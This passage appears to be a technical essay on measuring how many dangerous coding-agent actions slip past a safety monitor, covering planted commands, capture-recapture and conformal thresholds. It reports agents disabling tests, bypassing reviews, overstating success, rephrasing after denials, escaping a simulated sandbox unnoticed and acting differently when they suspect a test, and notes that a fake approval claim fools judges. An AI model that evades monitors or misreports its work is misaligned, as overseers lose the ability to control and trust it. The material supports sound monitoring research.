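Checking the cleared cases is just as difficult in studies of real agents. In 2026, researchers used model judges to look for misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own work. They found severe monitor evasion, such as disabling tests or bypassing a required review without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%.

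Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions, and the researchers revised them by hand. To validate the judge, they ran it on 100 random sessions, checked cases it had flagged as severe, and compared its results with a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

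Most of these checks guard against false flags, which is sensible for rare behaviour, but they show little about how many cases the judge missed. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to measure the judge's recall. The researchers also found that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were hard to detect because the judge had to check the entire transcript. The true rates could therefore be higher. They could also be quite different for other users, since one person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because those sessions contained explicit review rules for the agents to break.

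## Planting test commands and using a second detector

A stratified audit with 5,000 labels finds about 18 misses, so the company may want more actions that it already knows are dangerous. It can write such actions itself and plant them in real sessions. It can also run a second detector over the month's actions and check how many of the dangerous ones that detector finds got past the monitor.

### Planting a dangerous command

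A planted command is a stand-in that the monitor judges as though the agent had proposed it. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a danger type, a recorded session at random, and a point in that session where such an action could plausibly come up.
2. Write the command with the session's own file names, servers and branches.
3. Have two reviewers confirm that the policy forbids the command and that nothing the user said authorises it.
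4. Give the monitor the transcript up to that point, with the planted command as the agent's next action.
5. Record the verdict, the score and the monitor's version, and discard the copy.

Working on a copy is the main safeguard, because nothing happens after the monitor's verdict. *Ajar* never runs most of its test calls, and in Anthropic's study with paid testers, only the text of the prompt changed.

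Planting commands in live sessions is riskier. Planted commands should travel on a path with no connection to the machine, so that they can't run if the monitor allows them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so blocks on planted commands could interrupt someone's work unless the company leaves them out of that count. The company should also keep planted commands out of the agent's history and the monitor's ordinary statistics.

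Testers can also make the command itself harmless, for example by pointing it at an empty folder, but this may invalidate the test. Auto mode's classifier is now shown whether the repository has uncommitted work before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards that work. If there is none, the command destroys nothing, and a monitor may well be right to allow it.

### How many commands to plant

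For a miss rate *p* and a 95% interval of plus or minus *h*, the number of planted commands is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *h*²

| Danger type | Expected miss rate | For ±5 points | For ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive deletion | 10% | 139 | 865 |
| Weakened security setting | 40% | 369 | 2,305 |
| Unknown, worst case | 50% | 385 | 2,401 |

If the company planted equal numbers of deletions and weakenings and pooled the results, it would get a miss rate of 25%. It has to weight the two rates by how often each type occurs in deployment, which gives 19%. If it knew those proportions exactly, about 720 planted deletions and 500 planted weakenings would put the overall rate within 2 points. The stratified audit was much less precise, with a standard error of 6.8 points. But the narrower interval from planting applies only to commands like the planted ones.

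The commands also have to differ from one another. *Ajar* generated 10,471 tests from 97 tasks, but using more than a quarter of each task's tests hardly changed its scores. It therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling tasks instead of tests. The company should count variations of the same command as one command.

A company usually has to estimate the mix of dangerous commands by dividing the confirmed blocks of each type by the monitor's catch rate for that type. An unrealistic test therefore distorts both the miss rate for a type and that type's share of the mix. Suppose the planted weakenings are too obvious, so the monitor misses only 20% of them, compared with 40% of real ones. The company would conclude that its 180 confirmed blocks came from 225 weakenings instead of 300, and that the monitor missed 45 of them instead of 120. Its overall estimate would be 12.4%.

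### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

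In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing. But screeners caught an average of 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the projections. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of projections to catch 90% of actual threats.

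The 79% also depends on how hard the testers made the tests, so it isn't the hit rate for real smugglers either. The odds of finding an item in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. This suggests that planted commands are more reliable for comparing two versions of a monitor than for estimating its miss rate once deployed.

The screeners' hit rate on projections rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when hit rates approach 90%, because this makes it easier to tell good screeners from poor ones. A company estimating a miss rate should not do the same, because if it keeps dropping the commands its monitor catches, the measured miss rate will rise even though the monitor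 hasn't changed.

Some projections also look wrong in their surroundings. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 screeners. The threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it in about one image in six, and screeners missed such threats about 6.5 percentage points less often. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate on projections would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, were not clearly easier or harder to detect. Flaws were rarer in moderately full bags than among loose items in a tray, so Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend choosing the bags more carefully. The company can choose sessions more carefully too, because a command that deletes a database will stand out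 in a session about the colours of a web page.

### Permission in the surrounding session

Planting an obviously dangerous command tests whether a monitor recognises danger, but most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined happened because the monitor misjudged whether the user had consented. A tester who plants a mass deletion where nobody has mentioned deleting anything will rarely reproduce that mistake, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

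The company could use Anthropic's log of incidents to find better places to plant commands. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, a check before a deployment failed, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. The company could search its own sessions for failed checks and plant the same kind of retry there. It could also plant a command soon after the user approved a similar one, since the classifier sometimes treated a single approval as lasting consent.

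If every planted command came with a hint of permission, though, the measured miss rate would probably be too high. The company can treat actions with and without such hints as separate danger types and weight each type by how common it is in deployment. It will have to estimate those frequencies from its confirmed blocks and the few misses its audit found.

*Ajar* tests a defence by giving it tool calls that an ordinary task doesn't need and counting how many it allows. Auto mode is part of a closed product, so the researchers couldn't send calls directly to its classifier and had to instruct the agent to propose them. They put this instruction in the system prompt because, when it was in the user's message, it looked like permission and auto mode allowed every call. Anyone planting commands should leave the user's messages unchanged and make the command look like the agent's own idea.

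The results in *Ajar* also depend on what counts as a miss:

| What *Ajar* counted | Share auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| Unneeded calls, all equal | 53.7% |
| Unneeded calls, weighted by harm | 30.1% |
| Attacks from the underlying benchmark | 12.7% (74 of 581) |

Unneeded calls include harmless ones, such as checking an account balance, so the 53.7% is not a miss rate for dangerous actions. The result for the attacks is closer to one, since each attack aims at something harmful. The agent proposed only 3,150 of the 3,551 calls it was supposed to. Auto mode also received each call without any earlier calls, so the test shows little about how it behaves midway through a long session.

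### Estimating misses from a second detector

A second detector requires no invented commands. Suppose the company runs another model over all 1,000,000 actions without showing it the monitor's verdicts. Reviewers check every action it flags and confirm that 400 are dangerous. The monitor had blocked 350 of these and allowed 50.

If the detector is equally likely to find an action whether or not the monitor caught it, those 400 are a fair sample for judging the monitor. The estimated miss rate is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. The monitor's 810 confirmed catches should then be 87.5% of all dangerous actions, which gives the total:

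estimated total = caught by monitor × found by detector ÷ found by both = 810 × 400 ÷ 350 ≈ 926

This is the capture-recapture, or Lincoln–Petersen, estimate. Ecologists mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same calculation for two inspectors who look for defects independently.

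The company's true figures are 1,000 dangerous actions and a miss rate of 19%:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector found | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Detector overlooked | 460 | 140 | 600 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The company can't see the 140 actions that both overlooked. The formula puts them at 66.

The usual confidence interval gives no warning of this. With *a* and *b* for the two detectors' counts and *m* for the overlap, the variance of the total is approximately

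(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) ÷ [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

For the company, this gives a 95% interval from about 900 to 951, which excludes the true 1,000. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used this formula on two text classifiers, one based on keywords and one on meaning. The classifiers flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91. The study treats the result as a diagnostic instead of a population total, because the estimate is too low when classifiers tend to find the same cases.

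Counting unconfirmed flags pushes the estimate up, because two detectors seldom raise the same false flag, so false flags lower the share of flags they have in common. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) simulated error-prone tests on 5,000 people, 500 of them ill. In one setting, the uncorrected estimate of the number ill averaged 697.

### When both detectors find the same cases easy

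The company's detector found 43% of the dangerous actions the monitor had caught but only 26% of those it had missed. Both tend to catch obvious deletions and miss actions that resemble something the user asked for. They therefore overlap more than the formula assumes, which makes its estimates of the total and the miss rate too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that epidemiologists often see the same pattern in lists of patients. With the paid testers as the second detector, the formula would have put auto mode's miss rate at 4.2% instead of the true 11.0%.

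The size of the bias follows from the detector's two success rates:

true odds of a miss = estimated odds × (share found of the monitor's catches ÷ share found of its misses)

The company's estimated odds of a miss are 50 to 350, or 1 to 7. If the company believes the second detector is between half as likely and just as likely to flag a dangerous command the monitor missed as one it caught, the miss rate lies between 12.5% (just as likely) and 22.2% (half as likely), before sampling error. The company could roughly estimate this relative likelihood by running the detector on the planted commands. If it had chosen the second detector for being good at finding what the monitor overlooked, 12.5% could be too high.

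Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as preference judges, found about as much correlation between providers as within one. Even different kinds of models can share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the commercial model Jev. Some of these errors may come from disagreement among the human raters, but the study's data can't separate that from other causes.

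Auto mode's own two stages cannot serve as the two detectors, because the second never finds anything the first overlooked.

Dividing the actions by danger type can remove part of the bias. Suppose the detector is good at deletions and poor at weakenings, like the monitor:

| Danger type | Found by detector | Of these, monitor missed | Estimated miss rate | Confirmed blocks | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
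| Destructive deletion | 367 | 37 | 10.1% | 630 | 701 |
| Weakened security setting | 33 | 13 | 39.4% | 180 | 297 |
| Both, added up | 400 | 50 | 18.8% | 810 | 998 |

The estimate is now almost right, because in this example the two detectors succeed independently within each type. It is also less certain, because the rate for weakenings is based on 33 actions and has a 95% interval from about 25% to 56%. If hints of permission also easily fool both detectors, the company would have to separate the actions by whether such hints are present as well.

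A third detector can measure part of the dependence between the first two. Suppose it finds 405 dangerous actions, 31 of them new:

| | Monitor and detector | Monitor only | Detector only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third detector found | 175 | 184 | 15 | 31 |
| Third detector overlooked | 175 | 276 | 35 | unknown |

Every count in the top row is known, so the company can calculate how strongly the first two detectors' successes are associated. The odds ratio is (175 × 31) ÷ (184 × 15), or about 1.97, where 1 would mean independence. If the ratio is the same in the bottom row, the unknown count is 1.97 × 276 × 35 ÷ 175, or about 109. That brings the total to 1,000 and the miss rate to 19%. Using only the monitor and the third detector would have given 11.4%.

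This works only because the ratio is the same in both rows. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that a small mistake in such assumptions can matter even with three samples. In its example, the second sample includes 60% of the cases in the first and 50% of the rest, but the estimator assumes that the two are independent. The three samples together cover 87.5% of the population, but the estimated coverage is 95.4%. In a population of 1,000, the estimate would be 42 unseen cases when there are actually 125.

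The two lists are guaranteed to be independent if the second is a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the first list can then be unrepresentative to any degree. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds conditions, including that the sample is drawn after the first list has closed and that testing is free of error. But 5,000 random actions would include only about five dangerous ones, so the company would again face the problem of auditing rare misses.

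### Reviewing disagreements

Reviewers can save effort by labeling only the actions on which the monitor and the detector disagree. The company would find 50 misses this way, perhaps by labeling a few hundred actions, and could use those misses to improve the monitor. Notaro and colleagues propose using their classifier to audit an existing set of rules, although they trained it on labels that those rules produced and experts corrected.

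The 50 misses put the miss rate at 50 out of 860, or 5.8%, at minimum. How much higher it is remains unknown, because reviewers never open the actions that both detectors cleared. The disagreements would be the same whether those actions included 0, 140 or 1,400 dangerous ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of model judges, whose disagreements can expose ambiguous cases but not errors that all the judges share. It also describes another study's proof that the correlation between pairs of judges is not enough to work out how often all of them are wrong. If there were 50 more misses that none of the company's three detectors could recognise, every known count in its tables would stay the same. Finding them would require labelling actions that all three detectors cleared.

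### Complaints and incident reports

Users act as another detector, though a very incomplete one. They complain about damage, so their reports include commands the monitor missed but not ones it caught. If the company used ten complaints as the second list in the capture-recapture formula, all ten would be misses and the estimated miss rate would be 100%.

Complaints are more useful for checking the second detector. If it had flagged three of the ten misses that users reported, it presumably finds about 30% of such misses, so its 50 finds would imply about 167 misses in all. With only ten complaints, the total could be from about 80 to 460. The estimate would be too low if users mainly noticed deletions, which the detector is good at finding. In the example divided by danger type, the detector found about half of the missed deletions, so ten complaints about deletions would suggest only about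 100 misses in all.

Incident reports can also reveal a danger that nobody thought to plant. Anthropic's log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. If the invented company received a report like that, it should add a third danger type to its existing two, plant examples of it, and search past sessions for more, even though a single report gives almost no information about how common the problem is.

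## Setting a threshold with a guarantee and keeping the estimate valid

So far the invented company has taken its monitor's threshold as given and estimated how many dangerous actions get past it. It can also choose an acceptable miss rate first and then look for a threshold that achieves it. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. But the guarantee holds only for dangerous actions like those used to set the threshold, so the company also has to watch for changes in its agents, tools or monitor.

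### Conformal risk control

The company needs *n* labelled dangerous actions that nobody used to build the monitor. It picks the highest threshold, and so the one with the fewest false alarms, at which

(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

With 52 examples, the number in Anthropic's overeager set, a 5% target permits one miss, because one miss gives 2 ÷ 53, or 3.8%, and two give 3 ÷ 53, or 5.7%. The company could meet a 1% target only by blocking everything, because even zero misses gives 1 ÷ 53, or 1.9%. To avoid that, it would need at least 99 examples for a 1% target and 19 for a 5% target.

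The added 1 stands for the next dangerous action. If the company permits one miss among its 52 examples, it blocks every action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest example. A new dangerous action gets through only if it scores lower than that example, which would make it one of the two lowest of 53. If the new action is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, its chance of getting through is at most 2 in 53.

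That "if" is the exchangeability condition, which requires that reordering the old examples and the new action not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same source meet it. For a miss rate, only the dangerous actions have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, but not if dangerous actions start to look different or the mix of danger types changes.

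*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) also requires that moving the threshold in one direction never reduces the loss. If the loss doesn't meet this requirement, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Misses on a fixed list of actions meet it, because a higher threshold can only let more of them through. Misses per session may not, because a stricter monitor could provoke more retries, some of which succeed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps and shows that the guarantee depends on the stability of the chosen threshold, which offers a way to handle such cases.

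### On average or with high probability

The 3.8% is an average over all the sets of 52 examples the company might have drawn, so the true miss rate with its actual set could be higher. With one miss permitted, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 26% of such sets.

A stricter version of the method limits how often this happens, usually to 5% of sets. For a 5% target, 52 examples are then too few even if the company permits no misses, because 52 actions would all be caught 6.9% of the time at a true miss rate of 5%. The company's full collection of 1,000 dangerous actions is large enough for either version:

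| Target miss rate | Examples needed, on average | Examples needed, 95% confidence | Misses permitted in 1,000, on average | Misses permitted in 1,000, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 49 | 38 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9 | 4 |

The monitor currently misses 190 of the 1,000. To get down to 49, the company would have to block all 5,194 of the allowed actions just below the current threshold and some of the 90,000 in the middle group. If the misses in that group are evenly spread, the company would block about 25,000 more actions a month, nearly all of them by mistake. The false-alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to about 2.9%.

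Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both versions on monitors that read a language model's answer as it appears and raise an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. They mainly controlled false alarms, which both versions kept within the limit. That limit does not cover missed harmful answers, and how many of these answers the monitors caught depended on the score. They caught nearly all of them on a dataset whose training portion had been used to train the scoring model, but fewer than 80% on a set of hostile conversations scored by a general safety model.

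In an experiment in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), the guarantee was useless in practice. Ray had 23 models judge 35 forbidden and 97 permitted instructions, using half of the data to set each threshold. With a 5% target, the method set every threshold to block everything. This was due more to the sample size than to the models. With at most 18 forbidden instructions for setting the threshold, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%, without blocking everything, so even a perfect judge would have been given the same threshold. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the forbidden instructions and blocked 78% of the permitted ones.

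Guarantees for whole sessions need even more data. Ray's basic method divides the target by the number of steps. A company that wanted at most 5% of ten-step sessions to go wrong would therefore need a 0.5% target per action, which requires at least 199 examples. Setting the threshold on whole sessions avoids this division.

### A separate threshold for each danger type

Suppose the company had set its threshold on its original test set of 700 deletions and 30 weakenings. A 5% target permits 35 misses in 730. If 28 of these were deletions and 7 were weakenings, the miss rates would be 4% for deletions and 23% for weakenings. In deployment, where weakenings make up 30% of dangerous actions, the overall miss rate would be 9.8%, almost twice the target.

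Setting separate thresholds for commands that delete files and commands that change security settings would prevent this. If the expected miss rate for each type is at most 5%, the overall expected miss rate is also at most 5%, whatever the mix of the two types. But with only 30 examples of commands that change security settings, the company would have to choose a threshold for that type at which the monitor misses none of them.

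*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the parts of a tool call. For example, hidden text in an email might change the account a payment goes to but not the amount. The paper sets a separate threshold for each type of field, such as destinations (including accounts and recipients) and credentials. Destinations made up about 12% of the fields in its data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could have allowed violations in about 8% of destinations.

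The researchers had at most 22 credentials for setting any one threshold, so they had to pool them with destinations and commands. The pooled guarantee could hold even if the detector did badly on credentials. Limiting the miss rate on credentials alone to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 examples, and the researchers had about 91 across all six models.

The study limits misses as a share of all fields, including those nobody attacked, so its limits don't apply to the miss rate itself. This made little difference in the benchmarks, where attacks affected roughly 85% to 94% of destinations. But in the invented company's traffic, where 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that allowed everything would easily meet a 1% limit of this kind. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version calculated only on attacked fields, which a company should use.

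They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested them on eight combinations of new attacks and models, with a 2% limit on violations. Separate thresholds stayed within the limit every time, compared with 57.5% of the time for a single conformal threshold. But separate thresholds chosen without the conformal correction did just as well, so the improvement came from using separate thresholds. The correction did help when the researchers reset the thresholds on labelled data from the new conditions. The thresholds then stayed within the limit 97.5% of the time with the correction and 89.4% without it.

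This protection reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 35.1% without any defence to 9.9% when the system rejected every flagged call. These figures come from replayed sessions, in which agents could not try something else after a rejection.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows how quickly a calibrated threshold can fail. The study tested a filter that flags an agent's email reply if it resembles the retrieved text too closely. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies. If new legitimate replies are exchangeable with those 192, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 4 ÷ 193, or about 2.1%.

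The filter flagged none of the 192 calibration replies. On new legitimate replies, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from another. The four kinds of task were the same, but the requests used new templates and the source records had a new format. The filter had raised no false alarms in an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared templates. The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 templates, so they varied much less than 192 replies from separate templates would.

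A guarantee on the miss rate can fail in the same way. Rahman and colleagues show that the expected miss rate after a change is at most the target plus the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. But the company would need labelled dangerous actions from its new traffic to estimate that distance, and it could use those to set a new threshold instead.

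### What changes a miss rate, and what shows

Some changes leave signs in traffic that nobody has labelled. Each of them can also happen without any sign:

| Change | Sign in unlabelled traffic | When nothing shows |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | The block rate or the mix of suspected dangers changes | More dangerous actions and a lower catch rate cancel out |
| New tools or allow rules | A different share of actions reaches the monitor | The log contains only actions that the monitor checked |
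| Updated monitor | The old and new versions disagree on recorded actions | The supplier changes the model unannounced, and new misses equal new catches |
| Agents rephrase after a denial | An allowed action closely follows a similar blocked one | The agent words its first attempt to get through |
| Agents suspect a test | Their written reasoning mentions tests | They don't write the suspicion down |

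A clear change in the number of blocks can have more than one explanation. Suppose the company switches to a new agent model and monthly blocks fall from 4,806 to 4,400. If false alarms haven't changed, the monitor caught 404 dangerous actions instead of 810. The new agent may be proposing half as many dangerous actions, with the miss rate still at 19%, or it may be proposing 1,000 as before, with the monitor now missing 60% of them. Label-shift estimators would assume the first explanation.

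The second explanation is plausible for more capable agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports results from a test in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

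The monitor's miss rate for those attempts was at least 45%, since some failed attempts may also have gone unnoticed. The increase over earlier models may have come partly from an improved ability to hack rather than to hide. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

A new allow rule can make the monitor look better while making users less safe. Suppose the company stops checking edits to settings files, and 100 of the 300 weakenings are such edits. The monitor used to catch 60 of them, and now all 100 go through. Total misses rise from 190 to 250, which raises the miss rate from 19% to 25%. But the monitor misses only 150 of the 900 dangerous actions it still checks, so an audit that sampled only from its log would show the miss rate falling to 16.7%.

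After a monitor update, the company should run the old and new versions on the same recorded actions, because the total blocked can stay the same even if the new version allows some actions the old one blocked and blocks some it allowed. Apollo's retest of auto mode found both kinds of change. The company also needs to set the threshold again, since a score of 0.9 from the new version may not mean what it meant before. If a supplier can change the model without notice, running the monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions every week will reveal most changes.

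Blocking can also change what agents do next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a monitor. With a strict monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unmonitored run and 5 only in the monitored one. With a more lenient monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking created some of the attacks, although two runs of the same agent can also differ by chance if its output is random.

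Agents don't have to disguise a command much to get it past a monitor. When Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the judges read, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an agent added a claim like this after a denial, the log would show a blocked action followed by a similar allowed one, but an agent that had kept a note from an earlier session about which wording works would leave only an allowed action in the log.

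### Agents that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring whether such thoughts affect the model's choices. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used readings of the model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. They found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

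This matters most for tests in which the agent itself must propose the dangerous action. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test will propose fewer dangerous actions, and those it does propose may be unlike the ones in real work. AISI found that two earlier Claude models never spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about the test.

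Planted commands avoid part of the problem because the company writes them, so the agent's behaviour doesn't matter. But many monitors are language models too, and they might recognise a planted command as a test and judge it more strictly. Auditing recorded actions from real work is safer because those sessions weren't staged.

### When to repeat the audit

The company could combine cheap daily checks with less frequent labelling:

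| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Count blocks by type, the share of all actions that reach the monitor, and allowed actions that follow similar blocked ones |
| Every week | Run the monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions and on 100 newly written planted commands |
| Every month | Review the blocks and label 5,000 allowed actions |
| Before changing the agent model, monitor or allow rules | Compare the old and new set-ups on recorded sessions, and set the threshold again if necessary |
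| Soon after such a change | Audit allowed actions from the new traffic without waiting for the month to end |

The monthly audit can detect only large changes. Its standard error is 6.8 percentage points, so the difference between two audits has a standard error of about 9.6 points. A change of less than about 19 points would usually look like chance. Combining twelve audits lowers the standard error to about 2 points, but only if the miss rate stayed the same all year.

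### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of leaving out the true value. If the company calculates a separate interval every month and raises an alarm whenever one excludes 19%, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed.

Adding each batch of labels to the earlier ones and recalculating the interval doesn't solve the problem. Someone who does this after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of excluding the true value at least once, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of batches grows.

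If the company knows it will do exactly twelve audits, it can divide the 5% among them. Each interval then extends 2.87 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, which makes it about 46% wider.

A confidence sequence doesn't require the number of looks in advance. It is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them, however many there are, contain the true value. For planted commands there is a simple version. After *n* commands and *k* misses, keep every miss rate *p* for which

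probability of exactly *k* misses in *n* commands > 1 ÷ (20 × (*n* + 1))

Averaged over all miss rates from 0 to 100%, the probability of *k* misses is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The rule therefore drops a miss rate once the results are at least 20 times less probable under that rate than on average. The chance of ever dropping the true miss rate is at most 5%, for the same reason that Choi's running score rarely passes 20.

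Suppose the company plants 100 commands a week, choosing danger types at random in the deployment mix, and the monitor misses 19% of them:

| Commands so far | Misses | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 13% to 28% | 9% to 34% |
| 400 | 76 | 15% to 23% | 13% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 190 | 17% to 22% | 15% to 24% |

The wider intervals are the price of being able to look every week and stop at any time.

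The method assumes that the true miss rate stays constant, so results from before a change delay its detection. Suppose an update after the tenth week doubles the monitor's miss rate from 19% to 38%. The company would need about three more weeks of results to rule out 19% if it kept adding to the same sequence, but only one week, with 38 misses in 100, if it started a new sequence with the update. It should start a new sequence after every known change.

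*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related safeguard on language models that produce structured outputs, such as data extracted from text. Fixed conformal thresholds moved from one dataset to another missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. A check designed to stay valid however often someone looks at the results certified none of the 16. That check used the correct label for every output, which the company will have only for its planted commands.
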